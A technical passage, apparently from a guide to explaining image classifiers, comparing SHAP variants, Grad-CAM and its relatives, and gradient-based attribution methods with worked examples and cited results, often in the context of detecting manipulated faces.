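The number of queries grows with the square of the number of blocks. The recurrence that Rashid and colleagues derive gives 2,730 queries for 64 equal blocks, and single pixels in a 224-by-224 image would take more than a billion. In practice, the query budget runs out before the blocks are split into single pixels, so much of the map remains in rectangles. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook, leaving credit on whole blocks works well for images, where neighbouring pixels belong together.

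The tree also changes what is estimated. Partition SHAP computes Owen values, so it reveals each distant block only as a whole. For one player in a six-player game with groups of two, three and one, Rashid and colleagues list eight comparisons, while the Shapley value uses 32. Suppose a photograph contains three copies of a watermark, two in the left half and one in the right, and any one copy is enough for the full score. The Shapley value gives each copy a third of the credit. Partition SHAP gives the right-hand copy a half and each left-hand copy a quarter, however many queries it makes. According to a GitHub proposal to extend the package, values from a tree with several levels should be called Winter values, so the same numbers may appear under another name.

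### Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP

Deep SHAP uses the network's internal layers to compute SHAP values for pixels without masking. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value on a reference image. For each small component, such as a max-pooling step, Deep SHAP computes the Shapley values of the component's inputs and divides each by that input's difference from its reference value to get a multiplier. It passes these multipliers backwards through the network, multiplying them along each path and adding the products from all paths to a pixel. It then multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between the pixel and its reference value to get the pixel's SHAP value.

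The individual steps in Deep SHAP can be exact for linear layers, max pooling and activations with one input. Chaining them is an approximation that treats the pixels as independent and the network as linear. Deep SHAP also needs software with a rule for every layer.

Gradient SHAP needs only gradients with respect to the input. It estimates expected gradients, an extension of integrated gradients, which innsight's *Expected Gradients* page defines as

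E[(x − x′) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x].

Here x is the image, x′ is a random background image and α is a random number between 0 and 1. Captum's *GradientShap* adds white noise to the image, picks a baseline, and computes the gradient at a random point on the line between the noisy image and the baseline. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between image and baseline, then averages over many draws. According to the SHAP documentation, the method is based on Aumann–Shapley values, an extension of Shapley values to games with infinitely many players, and integrated gradients differ somewhat from SHAP values.

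SHAP variants can give very different results even on a very small network. For example, a single rectifier can compute the sum of two pixels, capped at 1, as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). Suppose the pixels have values 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Either pixel alone is enough for the full output, so their Shapley values are 0.50 and 0.50. Deep SHAP gives 0.25 and 0.75, and so does Gradient SHAP without added noise, because both divide the credit in proportion to the pixel values. All three results satisfy completeness, and more samples would not remove the difference. A report should therefore name the SHAP variant it uses.

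### Independent and conditional filling

SHAP also needs a rule for filling the hidden regions. Independent filling ignores the visible regions and inserts grey or patches from other photographs. Conditional filling uses only content that fits what is visible, so a hidden mouth must match the pose, skin and lighting of the rest of the face. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two methods give the same SHAP values only when the features are independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated.

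In a simple example, two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 equally often. The classifier's score is the value of the left pixel, and it ignores the right one. In the image to be explained, both pixels are 1, so the score is 0.50 above its average. Independent filling credits the left pixel with 0.50 and the right with 0. Conditional filling credits each with 0.25, because the right pixel's value determines the left's, which the classifier uses.

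Conditional filling can also reduce the credit assigned to a region that the classifier does use. As with LIME-G, an inpainter may rebuild a hidden mouth, and SHAP then assigns part of the mouth's credit to the surrounding skin.

Independent filling is the better choice for explaining a classifier's decision because it cannot assign credit to a pixel that the classifier doesn't use. But it produces unnatural images and can cause missingness bias. Conditional filling has a similar problem when the classifier is a detector of manipulated faces, since a generative inpainter may leave the kind of traces that the detector was trained to find. An analyst can run both and be more confident in regions that receive substantial credit each time.

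Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations, then assume that features are independent in order to compute them. A guide to the R package shapr, *general usage*, also notes that Kernel SHAP assumes independence, and cites an extension for dependent features. Unless the features are independent, standard Kernel SHAP therefore does not converge to SHAP values as Lundberg and Lee defined them, even with unlimited masks.

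### Is SHAP better founded than LIME?

SHAP's uniqueness theorem, which people often give as a reason to choose it over LIME, applies only after the analyst has fixed the target score, the units and the rule for hiding them. Lundberg and Lee state the theorem "for a given simplified input mapping", which is the rule that turns a mask into an image. Changing 50 superpixels to 80, or grey fill to blur, creates a different game with a different unique answer, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either game. Prabhakaran and colleagues make the same argument about units, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

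For fixed units and a fixed fill, SHAP has an advantage over LIME. It has no kernel width to choose, and exact values always add up to the rise in score, a property called completeness. A region that never changes the score receives exactly 0, whereas LIME gave the background of the face −0.002. The usefulness of completeness depends on the question. An analyst who wants to know what would happen if the mouth were hidden needs the occlusion value. Shapley values for a photograph also depend heavily on scores for images with almost everything hidden, where the classifier may behave erratically.

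The experiments in the 2017 paper offer limited support for SHAP on photographs. In one study, participants divided a $5 prize among three men who had scored 5, 4 and 0, with the best score determining the prize. The Shapley division is $3, $2 and $0, and people's answers to this and a similar problem agreed more closely with SHAP than with the alternatives. This suggests that people find the rule natural when they understand the game, but it does not test whether SHAP explains a network faithfully. Another experiment involved hiding 20% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits to turn an 8 into a 3, and the results favoured methods closer to the Shapley values. It covered 20 images, and both Kernel SHAP and LIME used 50,000 samples, far more than a typical run on a photograph.

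### Checking a SHAP map

Unconverged estimates are hard to spot because the total usually looks right. Kernel SHAP and Partition SHAP force their values to add up to the correct total, however few masks they use. For Kernel SHAP, the analyst should run the same seed test as for LIME, then double the number of masks and see whether the values change. For Partition SHAP, running more model evaluations shows whether the attribution in a bright rectangle comes from a smaller area within it. Gradient SHAP doesn't force the total to match, so a large gap means that the estimate has not converged, although a small gap can hide errors that cancel out.

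Good benchmark scores don't show that the SHAP values have converged either. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested their own Kernel SHAP method on 200 images, using from 32 to 4,096 masks. The insertion score, which averages the class score as regions return in order of importance, rose only from 0.871 to 0.875 and stopped changing at 128 masks. Insertion depends on the order of the regions, so the SHAP values could still have been changing.

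A black baseline can make dark objects disappear from the map. For a linear model, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value of a feature as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If black replaces the average as the baseline, a black pixel has a difference of zero and receives no credit, however large its weight. A dark car, a pupil or a shadow can therefore look irrelevant even when the classifier depends on it. Repeating the explanation with a grey or white baseline shows whether dark regions gain credit. In tests by Prabhakaran and colleagues on photographs and satellite images, black had the lowest insertion score of six fills, 0.786 compared with 0.875 for grey. They attribute this mainly to the unnatural satellite images that the black fill produced.

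Pixel-level maps from Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP often look like speckle, with positive and negative values side by side. If the speckles move when the seed changes, they are sampling noise, and more draws will reduce them. If they stay in place, they come from the network's gradients or the chosen baselines. Adding the signed values within each superpixel gives a readable map and keeps the total the same. The values should be added before taking absolute values, because otherwise noise that would have cancelled out looks like importance. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) recommends reporting results at several region sizes, because coarse grids favour diffuse evidence, while fine grids can capture small details but are noisier.

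### Faster estimators

Recent methods save queries mainly by choosing better regions. Rashid and colleagues' ShapBPT keeps the Partition SHAP calculation but replaces the rectangles with regions from a tree built from the image. To build the tree, it starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges neighbouring regions, favouring pairs with similar colours, small areas and short outlines. A few splits can then isolate an object with a clear boundary.

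Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT on an artificial classifier whose score was the share of an object's pixels that were visible. The correct values are known to be equal for every object pixel and zero for every other pixel. Across 574 images, ShapBPT scored better at 100, 500 and 1,000 queries than the rectangular tree, which needed many more queries to match it. The test suits ShapBPT because the classifier responds to whole objects with visible edges. ShapBPT might help much less with a detector that responds to faint artefacts across the skin.

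MorphoSHAP applies Kernel SHAP to nested bright and dark shapes extracted from the image. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared it with other methods on ImageNet photographs, using up to 1,024 masks for each method that hides regions. These are their results for a ResNet-50. Deletion works like insertion in reverse, so a lower score is better.

| Method | Seconds per image | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
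| Kernel SHAP, 50 superpixels | 0.42 | 0.749 | 0.227 |
| Partition SHAP, rectangles | Not reported | 0.869 | 0.301 |
| ShapBPT | 0.24 | 0.802 | 0.182 |
| MorphoSHAP | 0.09 | 0.881 | 0.131 |

ShapBPT beat Kernel SHAP on both scores in a little over half the time. The rectangles did better than ShapBPT on insertion but worse on deletion, and Rashid and colleagues found the same pattern with their own ResNet-50.

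MorphoSHAP's lead is harder to interpret because Prabhakaran and colleagues scored it by inserting and deleting its own shapes, but used other units for the other methods. Its attribution step also leaves pixels outside every shape visible, so its baseline image is not blank. Its speed probably comes from having fewer units, since ten shapes have only 1,024 possible masks. Prabhakaran and colleagues expect it to work less well when a classifier relies on fine texture, which is a serious limitation for detecting manipulated images.

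FastSHAP shifts computation from explanation to training. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) describes it as a second network that learns to return all the Shapley values for an image in one forward pass, with a later version based on a vision transformer. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) compared FastSHAP with Kernel SHAP and three gradient methods on six image datasets, measuring how large a region each method needed to reach a chosen confidence level. FastSHAP generally needed smaller regions, while Kernel SHAP showed high uncertainty and needed substantially larger ones. A small region doesn't prove that the Shapley values are accurate, and a trained explainer can return the same wrong values on every run for an unfamiliar image. An analyst can check FastSHAP by running Kernel SHAP with many model evaluations on a sample of images, using the same regions and baseline.

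## Running Grad-CAM and its variants

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) scores only the original image, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP score hundreds of masked versions. It runs the image forward through the network, backpropagates gradients to a late convolutional layer, and combines that layer's feature maps into a heatmap. This requires access to the network's internal activations and gradients, and the heatmap has very low resolution.

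### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM generalises an older method called class activation mapping, or CAM. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed it for networks that end in a particular way. Global average pooling replaces each feature map in the last convolutional layer with its mean, and one linear layer turns the means into logits. If Aₖ(i,j) is the activation of channel k at row i and column j, and wₖ is the weight that the chosen class gives to channel k, the map is

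M(i,j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i,j).

The mean of M over the grid equals the class logit, apart from a constant bias term. Each cell therefore shows how much its location contributes to the logit, and CAM computes this without gradients or masks.

Many networks of the time had several fully connected layers instead of the pooling step. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers, added pooling and retrained, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. They also removed some late layers from GoogLeNet to get a 14 by 14 grid instead of 7 by 7. The finer grid located objects better, but the altered network classified slightly worse. These changes don't help someone who must explain an existing classifier, because retraining produces a different network.

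### From 224 by 224 pixels to 49 numbers

Grad-CAM gets the channel weights from gradients, so the network can stay as it is. If y is the target score and Z is the number of cells in a feature map, the weight of channel k is its average gradient,

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j),

and the map is the weighted sum with negative values set to zero,

L(i,j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i,j)).

In a ResNet-50, the first layers reduce a 224 by 224 pixel image to a grid of 56 by 56 cells, and later stages halve each side to 28, 14 and finally 7. The last stage has 2,048 channels, so the forward pass produces 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. The backward pass computes one gradient for each of these 100,352 activations. Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each channel to get 2,048 weights, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of the feature maps, which is a single 7 by 7 grid. The software then enlarges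 this grid by a factor of 32 in each direction to cover the image.

Each cell spans 32 by 32 input pixels, so a mouth 70 pixels wide is about two cells wide. A blending seam a few pixels wide cannot appear as a seam, however smooth the enlarged map looks. The same problem affects thin objects. *Grad-CAM* reports a segmentation experiment that missed bicycles, and suggests that even a 14 by 14 grid was too coarse for them. A cell's activation can also depend on pixels outside its own square. In the last layer of a ResNet-50, it can depend on pixels anywhere in the picture, although those near the cell usually have the most influence.

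### When averaging the gradients misleads

A last layer with two channels and a 2 by 2 grid is small enough to work through by hand.

| | Activations | Gradients | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | [4, 0; 0, 0] | [0, 1; 1, 0] | 0.5 |
| Channel 2 | [0, 0; 0, 2] | −0.25 everywhere | −0.25 |

Grad-CAM multiplies channel 1 by 0.5, giving 2 in the top-left cell, and channel 2 by −0.25, giving −0.5 in the bottom-right cell. The final step sets the negative value to zero, so only the top-left cell is bright in the finished map.

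However, the gradient of channel 1 at top left is zero, so a small change in that activation would not change the score. The positive gradients are at the other two corners, where the score would rise if channel 1's pattern appeared. Averaging the gradients gives the whole channel a positive weight, so channel 1 adds to the heatmap at its only active cell.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose multiplying each activation by its own gradient before summing over the channels:

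H(i,j) = Σₖ [∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)] Aₖ(i,j).

This gives 0 at top left and −0.5 at bottom right. If the network ends in one linear layer, these values are exact. The score is −0.5 plus the bias, and deleting the activation of 4 would not change it.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map when every cell in a channel has the same gradient, because averaging equal numbers changes nothing. Gradients are always equal in this way when the network ends in global average pooling followed by one linear layer. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets end this way, so the two methods agree on a standard ResNet-50 at the last layer before pooling. Both also match CAM when the target is the logit. The 2 by 2 example cannot occur at that layer in these networks, because its channel 1 gradients differ from cell to cell.

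Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can disagree when a network flattens its last feature maps and applies a single linear layer without pooling. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows each location's contribution in such a network and that Grad-CAM may not. Neither method has that guarantee in networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. The proof applies to locations in the last feature maps, so it does not establish which pixels produced the activations there.

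Draelos and Carin removed the pooling from ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 so that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM could produce different maps. HiResCAM's error against the locations the models used was zero by construction, so a second test, in which crowdworkers compared 250 pairs of maps, is more informative. Grad-CAM's maps looked like the better explanations even though they were less exact. For most of the 20 object classes, the crowdworkers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object.

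The difference can change a medical reading. Draelos and Carin show two lung findings on chest CT for which Grad-CAM highlights the body wall and heart, while HiResCAM, applied to the same model and scans, highlights the lungs. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) extends Grad-CAM to three dimensions by also averaging the gradients over depth, and attributes Grad-CAM's misplaced highlights to this averaging.

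### What the other variants change

Most variants keep the weighted sum but compute the weights differently. The last column below gives the top-left value in the 2 by 2 case, assuming the network ends in one linear layer and the target is the logit.

| Method | Change from Grad-CAM | Main computing cost | Top left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | None | One forward and one backward pass | 2 |
| HiResCAM | Keeps each gradient in its own cell | Same | 0 |
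| Grad-CAM++ | Keeps positive gradients and reweights them | Same in common implementations | 1.33 |
| LayerCAM | Keeps positive gradients in their own cells | Same, plus fusion if several layers are used | 0 |
| Ablation-CAM | Weights a channel by the score lost without it | One partial forward pass per channel | 0 |
| Score-CAM | Weights a channel by the score of the image masked with it | One full forward pass per channel | Depends on the image |
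| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the map by a pixel-gradient map | A further backward pass, to the pixels | Depends on the image |

Grad-CAM++ addresses a different effect of averaging. If a channel affects the score in only one of 49 cells, the average divides its gradient by 49, so a small object or a second copy of an object can fade from the map. Grad-CAM++ adds up the positive gradients instead, each multiplied by

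(∂²y/∂A²) / (2 ∂²y/∂A² + S ∂³y/∂A³),

where the derivatives are taken at one cell of the channel and S is the sum of the channel's activations. A convolutional network built from rectifiers is linear in small pieces, so the second and third derivatives of its logit are zero almost everywhere. Common implementations therefore use the exponential of the logit, which turns the fraction into g²/(2g² + Sg³), where g is the ordinary gradient. In the 2 by 2 case, the two positive gradients of channel 1 each get a weight of 1/6, so the channel's weight is 1/3 and the top-left cell gets 1.33. Grad-CAM++ still credits a cell with no local gradient.

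Grad-CAM++ is most useful when several instances of a class matter and the gradients vary across the grid. On a ResNet-50, the gradients at the last convolutional layer are the same at every grid position, so the dilution that Grad-CAM++ was designed to correct does not arise. At that layer, Grad-CAM++ discards channels with negative weights and reduces the relative weight of the strongest channels, which tends to broaden the map without necessarily making it more faithful.

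LayerCAM uses the same product as HiResCAM but sets negative gradients to zero first. This suits earlier layers, where the grid is finer and gradients differ from place to place. An analyst can combine a detailed early map with a coarse late one, but must choose which layers to use and how to weight them. The fine detail can also include noise.

Ablation-CAM sets one whole channel to zero, reruns the rest of the network and records the drop in score. This helps when the score has saturated, so that a small change to the channel has no effect but removing it does. A ResNet-50 needs 2,048 such tests at the last layer, though only the pooling and linear layer have to run again. If two channels carry the same evidence, removing either one may barely change the score, as with redundant regions in occlusion. On a ResNet-50, the drop equals the class weight times the channel's mean activation, and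 the map multiplies this drop by the channel's activations again. Strongly active channels therefore count for more than they do in CAM, and the map's cells no longer add up to the logit.

Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph, scales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the photograph by it. The network scores the result, and that score becomes the channel's weight. This avoids noisy or vanishing gradients, but a ResNet-50 needs 2,048 full forward passes. Score-CAM uses no gradients, but it is not model-agnostic because it needs the feature maps. It also brings back the choice of baseline, since multiplying by values near 0 turns parts of the photograph black. It is a reasonable second check when gradients look unreliable and the analyst can run the extra passes.

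Guided Grad-CAM adds pixel-level detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the result of guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation sends gradients back to the pixels but lets only positive gradients through each rectifier, and only where the rectifier was active. The multiplication restricts the detail to the bright area of the Grad-CAM map, so a map for "tiger cat" can show the cat's stripes. Draelos and Carin cite earlier work that found convincing Guided Grad-CAM maps even after the network's learned weights had been randomised. Guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image, so crisp stripes in the map are weak evidence that the classifier used stripes. Guided Grad-CAM is therefore more useful for illustration than for deciding between two explanations of a decision.

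### The family in 2026

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on CAM methods published since 2016. The count understates the literature because the review leaves out studies that only apply Grad-CAM and covers only selected publishers. Its main finding is that the field has shifted from explaining one class score with one coarse layer towards methods that compare classes, combine layers or work with transformers. It finds no weighting rule that is faithful, produces high-resolution maps, needs little computation and works on any model.

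Several recent methods are designed to make the gradient-free approach faster. Cluster-CAM groups similar feature maps before scoring them. ReciproCAM perturbs positions in the feature maps instead of masking the image, and is reportedly 148 times as fast as Score-CAM. Other methods change how the weights are computed. Integrated Grad-CAM accumulates gradients along a path, Relevance-CAM replaces gradients with propagated relevance, and LIFT-CAM and ShapleyCAM connect the weights to Shapley values. These methods still require choosing a path, a propagation rule or reference activations.

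CAM methods do not all explain the same thing. Eigen-CAM takes the main component of the feature maps without needing a class, so its map may be the same for "genuine" and "manipulated". Some newer methods refine the regions with SAM, a segmentation model, or DINO, a model trained without labels. Eshghi and colleagues warn that such maps partly reflect the added model. A sharp outline around a mouth may therefore come from SAM, while the detector itself supplied only a vague patch.

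The recommended details to report are the model and layer, target, normalisation, thresholds, number of passes and any outside models. For a standard ResNet-50, Grad-CAM at the last layer is still a sound first map. HiResCAM is the better choice for a network that ends in one linear layer without pooling, and a variant that runs the network repeatedly can be used as a second check.

### Choosing the layer

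Grad-CAM is usually applied to the last layer that still has a spatial grid. In the *Grad-CAM* paper's tests on VGG-16 and AlexNet, maps from earlier layers were progressively worse at locating the class. In a 200-layer ResNet, maps changed little between neighbouring layers but much more where the network shrank the grid, and maps from the earlier stages failed to locate the chosen class. Channels in early layers respond to edges and textures that many classes share.

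In a ResNet, "last layer" should mean the output of the final residual block, after the shortcut addition and the ReLU. CAM's exact decomposition does not apply to the output of the final convolution inside that block. An analyst can check the choice of layer on a ResNet-50 by explaining a logit and summing the 49 raw heatmap values before setting negative values to zero. The sum plus the bias should equal the logit. This property is completeness relative to a baseline of all-zero feature maps, which may not correspond to any real photograph.

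Moving back one stage gives a 14 by 14 grid with cells 16 pixels wide. But the gradients there pass through more convolutions and are no longer constant within a channel, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can differ, and neither has the guarantee. If the two maps agree, the finer detail is more credible.

The name "Grad-CAM" does not specify which layer was used. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) measured how much Grad-CAM maps changed when the input changed slightly. For one transformer, the value was 1.94 with one implementation and 0.27 with another, a gap the paper attributes to the software and the target layer. A report should therefore give the exact layer name and the package version.

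### Choosing the class

By default, software usually explains the class with the highest score. As with any logit-based map, a cell that raises the logits for "manipulated" and "genuine" equally will look important, although it doesn't affect which one the detector chooses.

Finer-CAM addresses this by explaining the difference between the target logit and the logit of a similar class. On a ResNet-50, subtracting one class's raw map from the other's gives the same result if it is done before removing negative values and rescaling. With only two classes, the difference between the logits is the log-odds of the decision. With many classes, the analyst has to choose which class to compare against, and an implausible choice makes the explanation uninformative. If a detector has a single output for "manipulated", reversing the sign of the gradient shows the evidence for "genuine".

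A Grad-CAM map can highlight an object even when the classifier gives that object's class almost no probability. *Grad-CAM* describes an image of a cat and a dog altered so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probabilities were 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for "tiger cat" and 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ for "boxer", yet the maps for those classes still highlighted the two animals. The paper presents this as robustness to adversarial noise. It also means that someone who saw only the "boxer" map could not tell how low that class's probability was, so every map needs its class score printed beside it.

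### Scaling and negative evidence

Most software rescales each map's values to run from 0 to 1 before colouring it. The top-left cell in the 2 by 2 case would become 1 whether its raw value was 2 or 0.002. Red areas in two photographs may therefore represent very different amounts of evidence. To compare maps, the analyst should export the raw values and draw all the maps on one scale.

Outlines drawn on a heatmap also depend on a threshold. Zhou and colleagues drew boxes around areas above 20% of the map's maximum, while *Grad-CAM* used 15%. Neither threshold corresponds to a boundary in the network's computation, so an outline should be shown with the threshold used to draw it.

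Setting negative values to zero removes evidence against the class. Suppose the positive cells of a ResNet-50 map add up to 9 and the negative cells to −7. The logit is 2 plus the bias, but the standard display shows only the 9, so a face with a borderline detector score could look clearly manipulated.

*Grad-CAM* justifies dropping negative values by arguing that negative areas probably belong to other classes. When they were kept, the share of images in which the method failed to locate the object rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a good reason to drop them when looking for objects, but a detector's evidence against a class is also part of its decision. Localisation error reveals little about whether a method handles that evidence correctly. In the same tests, taking the absolute value of every gradient, which mixes evidence for and against a class, reduced the error slightly from 59.65%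 to 58.19%. Most of the test photographs contained only one class, so the measure rarely penalised this mixing.

The simplest remedy is to show a signed map, as with LIME's coefficients. *Grad-CAM* also describes a separate map of opposing evidence, made by negating the gradients before the weighted sum. In the 2 by 2 example, this map is 0.5 at bottom right and zero elsewhere. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM discard negative gradients before summing over channels, so removing the final ReLU does not recover the opposing evidence.

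### Why some transformers break the method

CAM methods assume that the class score is a linear combination of spatially pooled feature maps, and that each cell in a map mainly describes its own part of the image. Convolutional networks with average pooling fit these assumptions well because their filters work on small neighbourhoods and preserve the spatial layout, and the pooling weights every position equally. Grad-CAM can still produce useful maps for networks that fit the assumptions less closely, such as VGG-16, but those maps don't decompose the class score exactly.

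A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers, called a token. Its attention layers update each token with a weighted mixture of information from the others. For a 224 by 224 image, the standard ViT-B/16 uses 196 patch tokens plus a class token, which is the only token the final classifier uses. Attention carries information from the patches to the class token with weights that themselves depend on the tokens, so the score is no longer a linear combination of pooled patch features.

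After the last attention layer, the patch tokens can no longer affect the score, so their gradients are zero and Grad-CAM returns a blank map. Nishankar and colleagues instead used the tokens entering the last transformer block, which still affect the score through attention. At that layer in ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM usually peaked on or near the object, so the map can still be useful even though the broken assumption removes the guarantee.

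Grad-CAM++ fared worse. In a test on 100 images, it failed to produce a usable map for 12 with ViT-B/16 and 78 with MaxViT-S, both of which mix information across the whole picture. It had no such failures with ResNet-50. The failures come from the fraction that sets the method's weights. After a rectifier, activations are never negative, so for a positive gradient the denominator 2g² + Sg³ stays above zero. Transformer features can be negative, so the two terms can cancel and make the weight enormous. Nishankar and colleagues argue that attention across the whole picture makes cancellation more likely. Their explanation is supported by results on Swin-B and PVT-v2, two transformers that restrict or condense attention, where Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ were almost equally stable.

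EfficientViT, which uses linear attention, a form that needs less computation, fails differently. It ends with a 7 by 7 grid, but Grad-CAM maps often highlighted corners and background. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that the attention layers spread information so widely that a cell no longer represents its own location. In 20 images, activity relative to its average varied about half as much across the grid as it did in Swin-B. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the networks also differed in size.

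Before using Grad-CAM on a transformer, an analyst should confirm that the gradients at the chosen layer are not zero and that the software has removed the class token and arranged the patches in the right order. Some implementations store the channels last, and averaging over the wrong dimensions produces a meaningless map. Even if these checks pass, the analyst should hide the part of the image where the map is brightest and score the image again, especially if the network uses linear attention.

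## Running pixel-gradient, relevance and random-mask methods

Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid cannot show a thin blending seam, and LIME cannot separate details inside one superpixel. Methods that trace the target score back to individual pixels can do both. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients need the gradient of the target score with respect to the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT also need a rule for every layer of the network. RISE and SOBOL, like LIME, need only the model's scores, but they hide cells of a regular grid instead of superpixels.

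### Plain gradients

The simplest pixel map is the gradient of the target score S with respect to the image. Simonyan and colleagues derive it by approximating the classifier near an image I₀ with a linear function,

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

Each pixel's value in the map is the largest absolute value of w across the three colour channels. One backward pass produces the whole map, whereas LIME's default run takes 1,000 forward passes.

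The result is a sensitivity map. It is bright where a tiny change to a pixel would move the score most, which can differ from where the evidence is. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-pixel example,

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The score rises from 0 to 1 as the pixel's value x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though setting the pixel to 0 would drop the score to 0. This effect, called saturation, can make the mouth look irrelevant to a detector because the evidence there is strong.

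Gradient maps of photographs also often look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that this happens because the gradient fluctuates sharply with very small changes to the image. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint to see, and recorded the gradient at one pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient changed significantly. They offer their explanation as a conjecture, since the scattered bright pixels could also accurately show what the network uses. Nishankar and colleagues warn that transformers such as Swin can also leave artefacts along the borders of their attention windows.

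Display settings change the map too. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer for ordinary photographs, because the gradients for "ball" can be negative when the ball is darker than its background and positive when it is brighter. They also cap values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

Plain gradients are better than LIME or SHAP for finding which small changes would alter the score, or when there are too many images for slower methods. They are a poor choice for explaining confident decisions, because saturation is most likely there.

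### SmoothGrad, VarGrad and guided backpropagation

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient, and averages the result over n noisy copies:

M(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂S(x + εₖ)/∂x, with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²).

Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They inspected 200 random images and judged the maps more coherent than plain or integrated gradients, but they had no correct answers to compare them with. They saw the most improvement for objects on a uniform background. The averaging also works with other gradient methods, including integrated gradients.

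The noise can destroy the evidence the map should show. On a scale of 0 to 255, 10% is about 25 grey levels, which could easily hide the faint compression traces that a detector of manipulated images relies on. Analysts can check for this by scoring the noisy copies, and reduce σ if the target score collapses. Noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range. For a pure black pixel, half the noisy values fall below 0. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.62% of the remaining speckle to these impossible values and proposes adaptive sampling to reduce it.

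Averaging gradients over noisy copies doesn't fix saturation. In the one-pixel example, suppose x can range from 0 to 2 and σ is 0.4. Only 0.6% of the noisy copies of x = 2 fall below 1, where the gradient is 1, so SmoothGrad returns about 0.006.

VarGrad uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean. Its values have no sign, and a pixel whose gradient is large but identical in every noisy copy gets 0, so a linear classifier would produce a blank map. VarGrad is more useful for finding where the sensitivity is unstable than for ranking evidence.

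Guided backpropagation, which supplies the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM, discards negative signals at every rectifier during the backward pass. It therefore misses the common case where two negative steps combine into a positive effect. In the one-pixel example at x = 0.5, raising x lowers the rectifier's output, which raises the score, so the plain gradient is 1. Guided backpropagation sets the negative signal at the rectifier to zero, so the pixel gets no attribution. Smilkov and colleagues found its maps the sharpest on some images, but it often failed on uniform backgrounds and was the weakest of the methods they compared at separating two objects in one photograph. It also did badly in the randomisation tests mentioned earlier, so SmoothGrad is the better choice for sharpening a gradient map.

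### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid saturation by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline image x′ to the actual image x. The attribution of pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With a black baseline, the path is a series of images that brighten from black to the full photograph. Software approximates the integral with an average over m steps, which takes m gradient computations.

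In the one-pixel example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the difference of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full rise in the score, whereas the gradient at the input is 0. With five steps, the software evaluates the gradient at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, gets 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and returns an attribution of 0.80. With 25 steps, it returns 0.96.

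The exact integral always satisfies completeness, so the shortfall means there are too few steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, and they recommend adding more if the total doesn't match. They needed up to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. A matching total doesn't show whether the baseline was suitable.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. They use a black image and mention random noise as an alternative. A low score alone isn't enough, because someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that it scores zero for "elephant", and the map would partly reflect the microscope. A detector of manipulated faces might give a black or random-noise image a high score, so the usual check of the baseline score still applies.

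Multiplying by the pixel difference makes black objects disappear under a black baseline, as with SHAP. Smilkov and colleagues point out that it can also copy a black and white edge from the input into the final map, even if the gradients have no edge there. Comparing the map with the averaged gradients before multiplication shows whether its sharpness comes from the gradients or from the photograph.

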